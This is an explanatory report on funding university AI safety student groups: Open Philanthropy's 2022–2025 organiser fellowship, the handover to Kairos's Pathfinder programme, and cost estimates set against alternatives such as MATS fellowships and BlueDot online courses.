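# Funding university student groups for AI safety research: the arguments for and against

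## What student AI safety groups do and who pays for them

A student AI safety group is a university club that teaches its members about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and often runs research or policy projects. AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, failure, or loss of human control over systems more capable than people. It includes technical research, such as testing what a model can do or tracing how it arrives at an answer, and work on law and government policy. Philanthropic funders pay for many of these groups, hoping that some members will make a career of AI safety.

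Funding for student AI safety groups pays for field-building, which means increasing the number or skill of people in a field rather than doing its research. The main funder is Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Since July 2025, most student AI safety groups have received their money and advice from Kairos, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports. People inside and outside the field disagree about whether this is a good way to produce researchers, or whether the same money, mentors and student hours would achieve more elsewhere.

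Student AI safety groups share much of their history with effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruism also has student groups, and for some years a single grant programme paid for both kinds. When Bergal and Zabel of Open Philanthropy presented that programme in August 2022, they knew of relatively few student groups working directly on AI or similar dangers, and named a new team at Harvard as one they were excited about. Many of the older figures on student groups therefore cover effective altruism groups, or both kinds together with no separate figures for each.

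### From a first meeting to a job

Field-builders use the term "talent pipeline" for the steps that take a person from first hearing about AI safety, through training and supervised research, to a job in the field. On a campus, people often first hear about it at a meeting with free food, though they may also hear about it from a friend or a news story. The Virginia AI Security Initiative, the group at the University of Virginia, opened its autumn 2026 programme with an interest meeting and dinner on 26 August and took applications for its courses until 6 September.

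Those courses are the second stage. Groups call them introductory fellowships, but they are unpaid and consist of weekly readings and discussion for newcomers. Admission is usually selective. Virginia offers one course on safety and another on policy. Georgia Tech says its student group's course lasts six weeks and covers both technical and policy questions.

A student who wants to continue then needs a first supervised research project. Some find one with a professor. Others apply to the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a part-time, remote programme run by Kairos that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for about three months. Kairos counted 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries in the autumn 2025 round. For the latest round, in 2026, it reports 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people, which would be about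 one applicant in twelve, or slightly more.

Selective research fellowships with experienced mentors are closer to temporary jobs. MATS is the one that student group members most often aim for, and AI companies and policy institutes run others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes one that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing resources and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and each must produce a substantial output such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Applicants need letters of reference but no particular degree. On the policy side, GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a January-to-April programme in which each fellow completed an AI governance project under expert guidance.

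The last stage is a job at an AI company, government body, university, think tank or nonprofit. Programmes often count placements, in which a member starts either a paid fellowship or a job. A fellowship ends after some months and its holder must then look for work, so a placement figure means little unless readers know whether it covers fellowships, jobs or both.

People don't have to go through the stages in order, and field-builders have added other routes. Kairos runs the Global Challenges Project, a series of short residential workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. It also runs the Generator Residency with Constellation, a nonprofit that provides workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. The residency is for generalists, which in this field means people who found, manage or run projects rather than do research. Student groups do most of their work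 in the first two stages and some in the third.

### A year in a student group

Student groups follow the university calendar. Their organisers, usually students themselves, apply for money in the summer, recruit in the first weeks of term, teach the introductory fellowship until examinations approach, and repeat much of this in the spring. Gaurav Sett founded Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative as a student in 2022. It now has a ten-member executive board, and Georgia Tech reports that more than 70 students take its fellowship each semester.

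Members who have finished the course can usually join a reading group, which works through newer papers without a fixed syllabus, and attend talks by visiting researchers. Organisers also meet members one to one. These conversations are mostly unrecorded, but they help organisers learn what each student is good at and suggest a professor to approach or a programme to apply to. Bergal and Zabel describe the job fairly: organisers lead discussions of difficult subjects, advise and manage their peers, put on large events and handle awkward personal matters, all without a full-time manager and alongside their own degrees.

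Projects vary far more than courses do. Members of the Georgia Tech group have demonstrated language models' security weaknesses on Capitol Hill, answered US government requests for information (notices agencies use to collect outside comment on policy), and run a war game for faculty at the university's applied research institute. They have also published papers at machine learning conferences. A new group at a small college may have two organisers and run only a weekly discussion.

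Every group has to decide how widely to recruit. In 2022, Bergal advised groups to keep a small core of members who discuss the subject often and in depth, and not to spend most of their effort on attracting more people, though she thought substantial outreach was worthwhile at the start of the year. A group that follows this advice will have unimpressive attendance, so headcounts are a poor measure of what funders get for their money.

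Student groups differ from professors' laboratories and mentored research programmes in who directs the work. In a laboratory, a faculty member supervises the research and answers for its quality. For example, Harvard University's *Kempner Institute welcomes spring undergraduate student researchers* announces awards that pay undergraduates for term-time research on the foundations of intelligence and its applications under affiliated faculty. In a mentored research programme such as SPAR, the programme chooses whom to admit, and a researcher outside the student's university supervises the work. In a student group, the students decide what to work on. Georgia Tech's group has faculty advisers, but they do not run it, and the university presents this as an advantage for uncertain research that an academic laboratory would find difficult to fund. The drawback is that a project can begin without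 review by anyone with research experience.

In practice people move between all three. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, recruits undergraduates from the group for his own projects and calls it "a third lab". What he learned in its fellowship helped him apply to MATS. Ishan Khire came to one general meeting in his first year, took the fellowship, and began research with a computing faculty member through people he met there. Their project uses AI to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins, which few people would class as AI safety research. Cases like these make it hard to count what a group produces, because a single paper or job can appear in the records of a student group, a laboratory and a mentored programme at once, and some of what a group leads to is outside AI safety.

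### Open Philanthropy's programme, 2022 to 2025

Before 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports effective altruism groups, ran the main programme for paying campus organisers. Open Philanthropy then launched its University Organizer Fellowship, which had a wider scope. Bergal and Zabel said it would fund groups on effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority), rationality, forecasting or AI safety, at any university in any country. By August 2022 it had offered funding to 47 (60 per cent) of the 78 organisers its staff had evaluated directly. Bergal wanted organisers who cared about the truth and understood their group's subject, and she ranked both above ambition. The programme referred organisers to other organisations for mentoring and training, which it did not provide itself.

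Open Philanthropy launched a second, much larger award at the same time, the Century Fellowship. It gave people early in their careers more than $100,000 a year for two years, and staff hoped some of them would be full-time group organisers.

The ordinary fellowship paid organisers a stipend and covered their group's expenses. According to Open Philanthropy's published terms, undergraduates in the United States typically received the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour for organising, and other part-time organisers $25 to $32. An undergraduate who worked ten hours a week for a fifteen-week semester would have received between $3,150 and $4,050. Full-time organisers started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month, with up to a quarter more for work that required technical expertise, and $10,000 a year for health insurance. Most grantees worked 15 hours a week or less, and they could spend a tenth of their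 paid time on their own learning. Group expenses, such as food and supplies, were commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year.

Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* lists grants totaling $6,798,374 from 2022 to 2024. That total also covers effective altruism and other groups and isn't broken down by type, so it doesn't show how much went to AI safety groups. The list of recipients' locations includes city groups, such as Effective Altruism Munich, that belong to no university. Separately, Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 to provide AI safety groups with advising, workshops, residencies and mentoring.

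### The handover to Kairos

Kairos began in mid-2024 by taking over two existing programmes, SPAR and the Fieldbuilder Support Program. The groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism had started the second, and Kairos made it independent of the Centre. It paired new organisers of AI safety groups with experienced ones, who advised them for three weeks or more. By Kairos's count, organisers at over 35 universities took part. An organiser at that time could therefore have a mentor through Kairos and apply to Open Philanthropy for money.

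In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already passed the effective altruism groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy said that its opinion of student groups had not changed, but that it generally wanted to move small grants elsewhere and believed Kairos could support organisers more actively. Kairos combined funding and mentoring in one programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship. Its fellows are the groups' organisers, not the students who take the introductory courses.

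Each group in Pathfinder begins with $500. The organisers then draft a budget with their mentor's help, and Kairos bases its longer-term funding on that budget. Groups can spend the money on computing time for research, speaker events, room bookings and food. Most student groups are not legal entities, so a charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, acts as their fiscal sponsor. It holds the funds and gives the organisers spending cards with a set limit. Previously, organisers received grants in their personal bank accounts, which complicated their taxes.

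Kairos promised to fund groups at about the level Open Philanthropy had, so Open Philanthropy's range of $2,000 to $40,000 a year is the best guide to what a group could expect in 2025. Kairos offers stipends to some graduate student organisers but mentions none for undergraduates, whom Open Philanthropy had paid by the hour. If Kairos applies its terms as written, undergraduate organisers are now unpaid, and a funder estimating what a group costs should include the value of their hours.

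According to Topaz, writing for Kairos, fellows must lead an AI safety group or plan to found one, and know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. Groups may focus on technical safety, policy, security or the welfare of AI systems. Kairos' application form for autumn 2026, *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*, takes about an hour and includes two short recorded answers. Kairos makes most decisions without an interview. It closed applications on 28 July, promised decisions by 3 August and scheduled the opening event for 7 August, so that organisers would have plans in place before students returned.

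Mentors normally have at least a year's experience of running a group. In the 2025 programme, Kairos asked them to hold three weekly hour-long calls and then a call every month or so. It paid them $100 for the first three calls and $300 for continuing through the semester, which is low given that some mentors have worked at well-known AI safety organisations. Organisers who no longer need a mentor can apply for money alone through Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*. They submit a budget for a semester or a year and get an answer within a month.

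### The sums and the numbers since then

In autumn 2025 Kairos reported more than $1.4 million in grants to student groups. By early September 2026 it had announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work, which it called one of Coefficient Giving's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. Most of that money is for things other than student groups, including SPAR, the Generator Residency, an expanded workshop series, a database for organisations to share information about promising candidates, and an incubator for new nonprofits.

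In a job advertisement, *Head of Groups*, which a recruitment site reproduced ahead of a deadline of 25 September 2026, Kairos puts the share for supporting student groups' work at $9.5 million over two years. That is 19 per cent of the total, or $4.75 million a year. Open Philanthropy's programme spent between $2.3 million and $3 million a year on groups of every kind, depending on how much of 2022 is counted, so AI safety groups alone are now due to receive considerably more than all groups together received from that programme.

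If $4.75 million a year were split among a hundred groups, each would get $47,500, more than the top of the old range. Either the grants or the number of groups must grow a good deal, or, as seems likely, part of the money will go to things other than groups' own budgets. Kairos plans to fund regional organisers who each serve several groups, set up residencies where organisers learn from other groups, found groups at leading universities that lack one, and support more student-run events. It was hiring a new team for this work in September.

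Kairos reports that Pathfinder grew from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. The lower number presumably comes from the older mentoring programme, when organisers who wanted money went to Open Philanthropy, so part of the rise reflects the merger of mentoring and funding. A group can also be counted more than once, because Kairos asks each of its main organisers to apply individually. The autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

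The number of groups has risen more slowly. An early notice from Kairos mentioned about 50 AI safety groups worldwide. By autumn 2025 Kairos put the number at nearly 100, and it repeated that figure a year later. By these figures, the number of groups stopped growing after autumn 2025, while more organisers from existing groups joined the programme. All the figures come from Kairos, which has not published a list of groups that outsiders could use to check them.

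The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, run by several current and former organisers with funding from Kairos, is trying to start more groups in the United States. It reports that only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group. Its members look for students who could found one, persuade them to try, and offer to do some of the early organising until the founder can apply to Pathfinder. They have published a list of 36 priority universities and colleges. At least nine of these, including Duke, Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania, are also on Open Philanthropy's list of places where it supported student groups between 2022 and 2024. Some of those earlier groups probably focused on effective altruism, and others may have dissolved when their founders graduated.

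## The case for funding student groups

Supporters have seldom written out their argument from start to finish, but since 2022 funders and organisers have relied on the same four claims:

1. Many people settle on a career while they are at university.
2. A student group can introduce them to AI safety for little money.
3. A few of those people will go on to contribute far more than all the others.
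4. Money makes groups better, and better groups attract and keep more of those few.

On this view, funding a group is worthwhile even if most members never work in AI safety, because the handful who do will justify the whole cost. The claim that money makes groups better matters most to a grantmaker deciding how much to spend, but it has the least evidence.

### Reaching students early and cheaply

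Much of the evidence on early contact comes from effective altruism. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020 of about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future. On average, they had first heard the ideas of effective altruism, or of similar movements, at 20, and thought the best age would have been 16, when they were still at school. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whose careers its staff or advisers already expected to do a great deal of good, so the survey provides little evidence about students who heard the same ideas at 20 and then did something else. The average age of first contact also depends partly on where the movement recruited. If its groups met mainly at universities, many people would first hear of it there, whether or not that was the best time.

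The claim that student groups are cheap is easier to defend. Open Philanthropy said in its terms for 2025 that groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year in expenses, with more for some larger groups. A group that spent $10,000 and took 40 students through its course would spend $250 per student. If two unpaid organisers each gave 300 hours, and their time is valued at $21 an hour (the bottom of the range Open Philanthropy once paid undergraduates), that adds $12,600 and raises the cost to $565 per student, which is still cheap for several weeks of teaching in small groups.

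Organisers who made the case for AI safety groups in 2022 added that these groups were easy to start. An organiser could use a published syllabus, advertise through a computer science department's mailing list, and lead weekly discussions for four to six people at a time. A student with only a few hours could advertise an online version of the course instead. Few people were running such groups. One organiser counted 16 student groups with substantial AI safety activities in the first half of 2022, nearly all of them among the more than 80 university effective altruism groups. The organisers believed that most students, including most of those interested in AI, had never heard of AI safety. That is less likely to be true now, and where students arrive already worried about AI, a group helps mainly by giving them something to do next.

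### Recruiting beyond effective altruism

Effective altruism groups were already teaching AI safety in 2022, so supporters had to explain why anyone should fund a separate kind of group. Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, suspected that people like her overrated their own route into the field. They had started with a philosophical argument about doing the most good, moved on to the long-term future and then to AI, and had put years of work and money into leading students along the same route. In the post she and Bergal wrote to launch the funding, Zabel doubted that anyone starting afresh would choose it. She thought a person newly convinced that AI might soon threaten human survival would more likely tell people so directly.

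Zabel (2023) argued this at greater length in *EA and Longtermism*, a memo she wrote in July 2022. She worried about losing people who found effective altruism too utilitarian or too abstract. Such people might still want to stop a reckless use of technology from killing them and their families, and they would need no philosophy to see why. She noted that people with no interest in effective altruism do much of the valuable work in global health and farm animal welfare. She was also uneasy about introducing students to a general movement while hoping they would end up in one particular part of it.

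Zabel and her colleagues also had practical reasons. They thought groups were strongest when their organisers knew and loved the subject, and some good organisers care about AI but not about effective altruism. Paying organisers well would also look less odd in an AI safety group, because people associate AI with high salaries, whereas an effective altruism group that pays its organisers well seems to be claiming that this is the best use of the money.

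Zabel admitted that she knew of relatively few people who had taken up full-time work on AI or biological risks after hearing only about the danger, though she thought this was less true by 2023. Readers of the memo raised other doubts. Jelle Donders argued that people who have learned to ask where they can do the most good will switch causes when the answer changes, while people recruited to one cause may not, and may become dogmatic about it. Nick Laing doubted that fear of a catastrophe would keep many people in the work for a whole career without a philosophy behind it. He also suggested starting such a group without drawing on effective altruists to see what happened.

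The early results don't settle whether AI safety groups reach students whom effective altruism groups would not. In spring 2022 the effective altruism group at Georgia Tech ran an AI safety course for 33 people, and its organisers reported that about 30 of them had had no earlier contact with the group. But the group was then only a semester old, so few students could have had earlier contact with it. At Stanford, according to *The Tree of Life*, the effective altruism group had spent a year moving towards AI, with dinners, retreats and a reading group, before a separate alignment group formed. The two kinds of group probably shared many of their first members. It would be more informative to ask people who join an AI safety group today whether they would have gone to an effective altruism meeting.

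Zabel's case only requires AI safety groups to find some people whom effective altruism groups don't, at a similar price, even if those people are no better. She proposed moving a moderate share of effort away from effective altruism outreach for a few years while keeping that outreach strong, and her evidence could support this.

### How much a few people count

Supporters mostly take for granted that people differ enormously in what they contribute. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* quantifies these differences using a model made for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and field-building. The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to a year's work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems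 reliable when given inputs designed to fool them). A professor's year counts as ten of these and an engineer's or doctoral student's year as a tenth, so in the model one member who becomes a professor is worth as much as a hundred who become engineers.

These weights are the judgements of the Center's staff and people who run such programmes, and the write-up describes its assumptions as first-pass guesses. With them, the model estimates that a top student group, like those at Harvard, MIT or Stanford, produces 50 quality-adjusted research years for $350,000, or about 140 per million dollars. For comparison, paying an exceptionally able scientist to spend a year on a highly relevant topic, instead of one with little bearing on safety, produces an estimated 170 per million. The student group does this well partly because some members are already doctoral students, whose research will start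 soon.

If the weights are roughly right, a funder should focus on how many members are likely to become leading researchers and care little about how many attend. This is a reason to pay for quality, if money can buy it.

### What higher pay would have to achieve

Zabel believed that higher pay could attract better organisers. She had heard many stories of promising people who were put off by low pay, some of whom then did work she thought less valuable. She also believed that moderate differences between organisers led to large differences between groups. She therefore argued that raising an organiser's wage from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money, other risks aside, if it made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than of median quality. She was not sure it would, but called it an experiment worth trying for a few years.

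Her post gives no total cost, but it is easy to work out:

cost of one additional very strong group = (rise in hourly pay × hours paid) ÷ rise in probability

An organiser who works ten hours a week for thirty weeks works 300 hours a year, so an extra $15 an hour costs $4,500 a year. If the pay rise has a 5% chance of making a group very strong when it otherwise wouldn't be, a funder who gives it to one organiser at each of 20 groups spends $90,000 a year and can expect one more very strong group.

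The answer depends heavily on the five points, which Zabel assumed for the sake of argument. The table gives the cost for other values, and for an organiser who works 15 hours a week.

| Rise in the chance of a very strong group | Cost at 300 hours a year | Cost at 450 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $450,000 | $675,000 |
| 2 percentage points | $225,000 | $337,500 |
| 5 percentage points | $90,000 | $135,000 |
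| 10 percentage points | $45,000 | $67,500 |

The calculation also assumes one paid organiser for each group. If a group has three and all get the pay rise, the cost triples to $270,000, unless the three rises together improve the group's chances by more than five percentage points.

Whether $90,000 is a good price depends on what a very strong group adds. Zabel supposed that a median group might have fewer than half as many strong members. If a very strong group has six in a year and a median group has three, the funder pays $30,000 for each extra strong member. If one in three of those goes on to a career in AI safety that would not have happened otherwise, each additional career costs $90,000. That is worth paying if the funder expects the person to do years of important research, but not if the funder expects a junior engineer whom an employer could easily have replaced. Zabel kept her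 cost-effectiveness estimates private, partly because they contained sensitive judgements about the value of particular kinds of work, so outsiders cannot tell how much she would have paid.

The Center for AI Safety's model allows a rough comparison. In that model, $90,000 spent on a hypothetical scientist would produce about 15 quality-adjusted research years. If a very strong group produces 50 and a median one 25, spending the same money on the pay rise produces an extra 25, so the pay rise is better value. That would hold even if it raised a group's chance of being very strong by just over three percentage points. But the group that produces 50 has a budget of $350,000. If output is proportional to spending, a very strong group with a budget of $40,000 produces about six, which is about three more than a median group of that size. The scientist would then be about five times better value.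 On these numbers, the pay rise is better value than the scientist for a large group with many doctoral students, but not for an ordinary undergraduate club.

Open Philanthropy paid undergraduate organisers, though by late 2024 its rates for them were well below $35 an hour. When it surveyed the organisers it had funded, they said that stipends had increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours, and some said they could not have organised at all without the money. Open Philanthropy called the average effect substantive but not enormous. Many organisers also said that they avoided mentioning their stipends, or that other students took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments. Open Philanthropy stopped accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December 2024, but it continued to pay graduate students, whose time it thought more valuable and whose pay seemed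 less unusual on a campus.

Open Philanthropy described the decision as difficult, and some supporters thought it was wrong. One commenter on the announcement objected that giving up cost-effective spending to look frugal wastes money, and would be awkward to explain to students the group hopes to teach about cost-effectiveness. Another wanted to keep stipends for students in financial need, since unpaid organising favours those whose families can support them. The survey gives some evidence that pay matters. But organisers were rating their own work, and more hours from the same people do not necessarily make a very strong group, so the survey can't provide the missing percentage.

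### Differences between universities

Zabel expected large returns mainly because groups had done much better at some universities than at others, even among the most prestigious. Respondents to the 2020 survey named 66 groups, mostly effective altruism groups at universities or in cities. In Open Philanthropy's analysis of the survey, groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 per cent of all the credit that respondents gave to groups, or 53 per cent when the analysts gave some respondents more weight.

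Better organisers could explain this, but so could several other things. The four universities had some of the oldest groups, which have had more time to influence people, while some other leading universities had none until 2016 or later. The four also admit unusually able and ambitious students, some of whom would have done well without a group. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the group they credited, so part of what they valued was the experience of running it. Finally, only 155 people had had any contact with a group, which is a small sample to divide among 66 groups.

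Even if organisers account for the difference, it doesn't follow that pay does. The best organisers might have volunteered anyway, in which case a higher wage buys the same work for more money. Good pay might also attract people who care mainly about the money, a risk that Zabel acknowledged. And if funders give more to groups that are already doing well, pay and success will be correlated even if pay didn't cause the success.

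A funder could test the claim by offering the higher wage to a randomly chosen half of a set of similar groups and comparing their members some years later. A rougher test would compare groups whose organisers lost their pay when undergraduate stipends ended with groups whose graduate organisers kept theirs. But Kairos took over most of the groups seven months later and changed the mentoring and grants at the same time, so the effect of losing pay would be hard to isolate.

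### A few strong groups or many new ones

Supporters who agree on all of this still disagree about how many groups to fund. Bergal set high standards for organisers because she thought an ambitious organiser who understood little could misrepresent the subject to many people and put off the most promising. She relaxed those standards for organisers who had stronger colleagues, who only handled logistics, or who were in remote places where few people had heard the ideas and no better candidate was likely to appear for years.

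It is hard to say how high the bar was in practice. The EAIF, a fund that also paid for effective altruism groups, put Open Philanthropy's acceptance rate at about 68 per cent, a little higher than at the programme's start, and its own rate for university groups at just under 85 per cent. These rates could be high because weak candidates did not apply, rather than because the bar was low. Kairos said when it took over that its bar would be broadly similar.

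Some supporters also want groups to be selective about members. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises organisers who expect very powerful AI soon to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. It recommends selective training and small gatherings of people who already know the subject.

The AI Safety Seeding Initiative counts 63 universities in the American top 100 that have no AI safety group. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, estimate that about 200,000 students attend top 30 universities without one. They argue that a group currently appears only when a student has learned about AI safety without one, knows that Pathfinder exists, and is willing to found a group alone. The founder also has to speak in public, become known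 across campus as the AI safety person, and take time from the other ambitious projects that such students tend to have. Chin and Rodskog bet that many capable students would do it if somebody asked and helped them. They tell readers to refer people even when the chance of success is low, but then interview each candidate about motivation, knowledge, initiative and free time.

Both sides can appeal to the belief that a few people account for most of the value, but that belief alone doesn't justify either policy. Suppose one member in fifty will do most of the good a group ever does. If an organiser can recognise that person at 19, it makes sense to keep the group small and give its best members a lot of attention. If nobody can, each new campus is another chance to find such a person, and a funder that supports only the groups that look strongest will miss some. Bergal's policy also depends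 on the assumption that weak organisers drive the best people away. She granted that weak organisers might instead do little lasting damage and that poor recruits might drop out later, in which case Open Philanthropy should have funded more people.

The Seeding Initiative has to assume that the few are spread well beyond the universities that already have groups. The 2020 survey gives this assumption mixed support. Of the credit respondents gave to groups, only 8 per cent went to those outside the top 15 universities, or 15 per cent in the weighted count. About 4 of those 15 percentage points came from Berkeley, which the analysts had left off their top-15 list. But a university without a group can't earn any credit, however good its students are. Rose saw possible room for much more influence at Princeton and MIT, where groups had so far had less than those at comparable universities. This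 evidence supports filling gaps at universities like Duke and Pennsylvania more than it supports working down the list to number 100.

Zabel's own numbers suggest that founding a new group is a cheaper way to add strong members than improving an existing one through higher pay. If a median group has half as many strong members as a very strong one, founding a median group adds as many strong members as making an existing median group very strong. A new group with $10,000 in expenses and one organiser paid $20 an hour for 300 hours would cost $16,000 a year, while the improvement through higher pay would cost $90,000. The pay rise would be the better purchase only if a median group had less than about 15 per cent as many strong members as a very strong one. The comparison leaves out the cost of finding and mentoring founders, and it assumes that the new campus has as many promising students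 as the old one. Neither seems likely to outweigh a more than fivefold difference in cost, though a campus with very few promising students could.

A funder can search widely for founders and still turn most of them down, as the Initiative can through its interviews. The two policies conflict when the only willing founder at a university is mediocre. Bergal's exception for remote places suggests that the case for funding that founder is stronger the longer the campus is likely to wait for a better one. A leading university may produce a better founder next year, and a weak existing group could get in that person's way. A small college that has never had a group may wait much longer, but its group is also more likely to close when the founder graduates. The Initiative hoped to have its first groups running in autumn 2026, so the earliest useful evidence will be how many of them find a second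 set of organisers.

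## The case for spending the money and time elsewhere

The opportunity cost of a student group is what the same money and time would have achieved in their best alternative use. A group can teach well and send a few members into the field, and still be a poor use of resources if a research fellowship or an online course would have achieved more. Hardly anyone has written out this argument specifically against student AI safety groups, but people who fund and run field-building programmes have made most of its points while discussing other topics.

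In 2024, the founders of Kairos worried that, if very powerful AI arrived soon, money spent on people early in their careers would mostly produce results too late. They seriously considered redirecting much of their work, but have since concluded that the best of these people enter the field faster than the founders had expected. Open Philanthropy's wish to hand over its small grants also fits the case for spending elsewhere, because judging an organiser takes a grantmaker's time even when the grant is only a few thousand dollars, and that time could go into larger grants.

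Another doubt concerns the kind of people the field needs. The essay *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that more of the research should happen in universities. In a comment on it, a reader called Simon wrote that the field needs a few researchers as good as Paul Christiano, a leading theorist of how to make AI systems do what people intend, much more than many very good but less extraordinary ones. He was writing about academics and did not mention student clubs. Still, like the clubs' supporters, he believes that a few people do most of the good, and a sceptic can conclude from this that funders should pay people who have already shown what they can do.

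### What a group uses up

A student group uses grant money, some hours from experienced researchers, many hours from its organisers, and its members' study time. Money is probably the least scarce of these at present. Kairos says it is expanding in 2026 partly because more funding is available. If a funder has more money than good projects to spend it on, a dollar for a student group takes little away from anything else. Money was scarcer in 2024, when MATS asked the public for donations because it expected to raise less than its ideal programme would cost.

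Funders can increase a budget much faster than they can increase the number of experienced AI safety researchers. In summer 2026, MATS had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. In a survey MATS ran in 2024, the mentors whom alumni found less valuable generally had very little time or experience. Fellows work full-time, so an hour of advice each week guides about forty hours of research. For a student who spends eight hours a week on a club project, the same hour guides a fifth as much work, and the student usually knows less about how to use the advice. A senior researcher with one free hour a week should therefore normally give it to a fellow.

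This is a weak reason to close a reading group, though, because students lead the discussions and other organisers do most of the mentoring. People willing to mentor also seem easier to find than good mentors. In 2024, 78 people applied to mentor in MATS's next winter programme, and MATS asked a team of expert advisers to choose among them.

Organisers' time may be the most valuable resource a group uses, because the qualities that make a good organiser overlap with those that research programmes select for. An organiser who spends 300 hours a year on recruitment, discussions and room bookings gives up the equivalent of seven and a half weeks of full-time work. Spending those hours working with a professor might lead to a first paper. For applicants to its empirical track in 2026, MATS used a formula that gave 50 per cent of the weight to research skills, 35 per cent to technical execution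 and 15 per cent to soft skills. Running a club instead of doing research would mostly improve a student's soft skills.

Running a group is good training for a student who would rather found or manage organisations than do research. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and Kairos wants first-hand experience of university groups in its Head of Groups, a job that pays at least $140,000 a year. A student who would make an excellent researcher therefore gives up a lot by organising, while a future manager may give up almost nothing, but few students know at 19 which they are.

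The case for spending resources elsewhere is weakest for members' time. If 40 members a year each spend 20 hours on the introductory fellowship, that adds up to 800 hours. Most of those students will never work in AI safety and would probably have spent the time at another club, so the field loses very little. It loses more when a member with research promise attends weekly discussions instead of taking a hard machine learning course or trying to reproduce a published result. A good organiser can reduce that loss by quickly moving such members on to technical work.

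### Mentored fellowships

MATS is the obvious alternative for a funder who wants researchers, and it has published more about its costs and results than most fellowships. In its 2023–24 appeal for donations, MATS put the cost of taking one person through the whole programme at about $35,000, excluding staff time. It had eight full-time staff and ran two cohorts a year of about 60 fellows each. If each employee cost $120,000 a year, within the range Kairos now offers its generalists, staff would add about $8,000 per fellow and bring the total to about $43,000.

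Adding one more fellow to a cohort cost less than that, presumably because the office and staff were already there. Donations to the winter 2023–24 MATS programme paid for 8.5 extra people at $22,400 each, and MATS expected to pay $24,400 each the following summer. A place probably costs more today. In summer 2026 each MATS fellow received a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for twelve weeks, or $27,000 before housing, meals, travel and a research manager.

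Open Philanthropy recommended $2,321,550 for the research projects of a single MATS cohort in the winter of 2024–25. That is about as much as its university programme had spent on student groups of all kinds in an average year.

MATS also reports far better outcomes than any club could claim for its ordinary members. It says that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security and about 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. When it gave these figures, 446 fellows had passed through the programme.

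Figures like these depend on who answers surveys and on what counts as work. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents were doing alignment research, but only 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those asked. If none of the others were doing such research, the share of everyone asked would be 36 per cent. The true share was probably well above that, since some people ignore surveys because they are busy at work. More than a third of the respondents doing alignment research were working independently, which is often precarious and dependent on short grants. After the spring 2024 extension, a longer phase for 36 scholars, MATS reported that 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months and that 17 per cent had not found employment.

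The newest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. In an analysis of 106 of them, MATS lists 83 to 100 per cent of each cohort's respondents as working at an AI safety organisation, but gives 50 to 80 per cent or more in the accompanying text, without explaining the difference. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and recommends treating the survey as an upper bound on what the programme achieves.

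Some outside evidence suggests that the fellowships' figures are about right. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, and found roughly 80 per cent of alumni still in AI safety. He called the figure directional, as he had produced it quickly, judged by eye who counted, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Other programmes publish less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names former fellows at the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, but gives neither a placement rate nor a cost.

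None of this shows how many of the careers would have happened anyway. People who apply to MATS have often already decided to work on AI safety. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done otherwise, 24 per cent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21 per cent mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment (they could choose more than one answer). The programme probably changed the careers of many in the second group, but mainly improved work that the first group would have attempted without it.

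A rough estimate of the cost per additional career is still possible. Suppose a fellowship costs $43,000, 80 per cent of fellows go on to work in AI safety, and half of those would not have done so, or would have started later, without it. Each additional career then costs about $107,500. The cost rises to $215,000 if only a quarter of the careers are additional, and falls to about $72,000 if three quarters are. These figures depend on an untested guess about how many careers are additional. Some programmes are cheaper, such as AI Safety Camp. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become new researchers.

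### Online courses

An online course needs no campus, so it can admit a student or an engineer anywhere. BlueDot, which teaches AI safety online, made offers to 342 of the 450 applicants to its 2022 alignment course, at a cost of roughly £440 each. Of those 342 people, 18 were working on AI safety when they joined. Two years later, BlueDot counted 123 who were, using a January 2024 survey and a search of people's online profiles.

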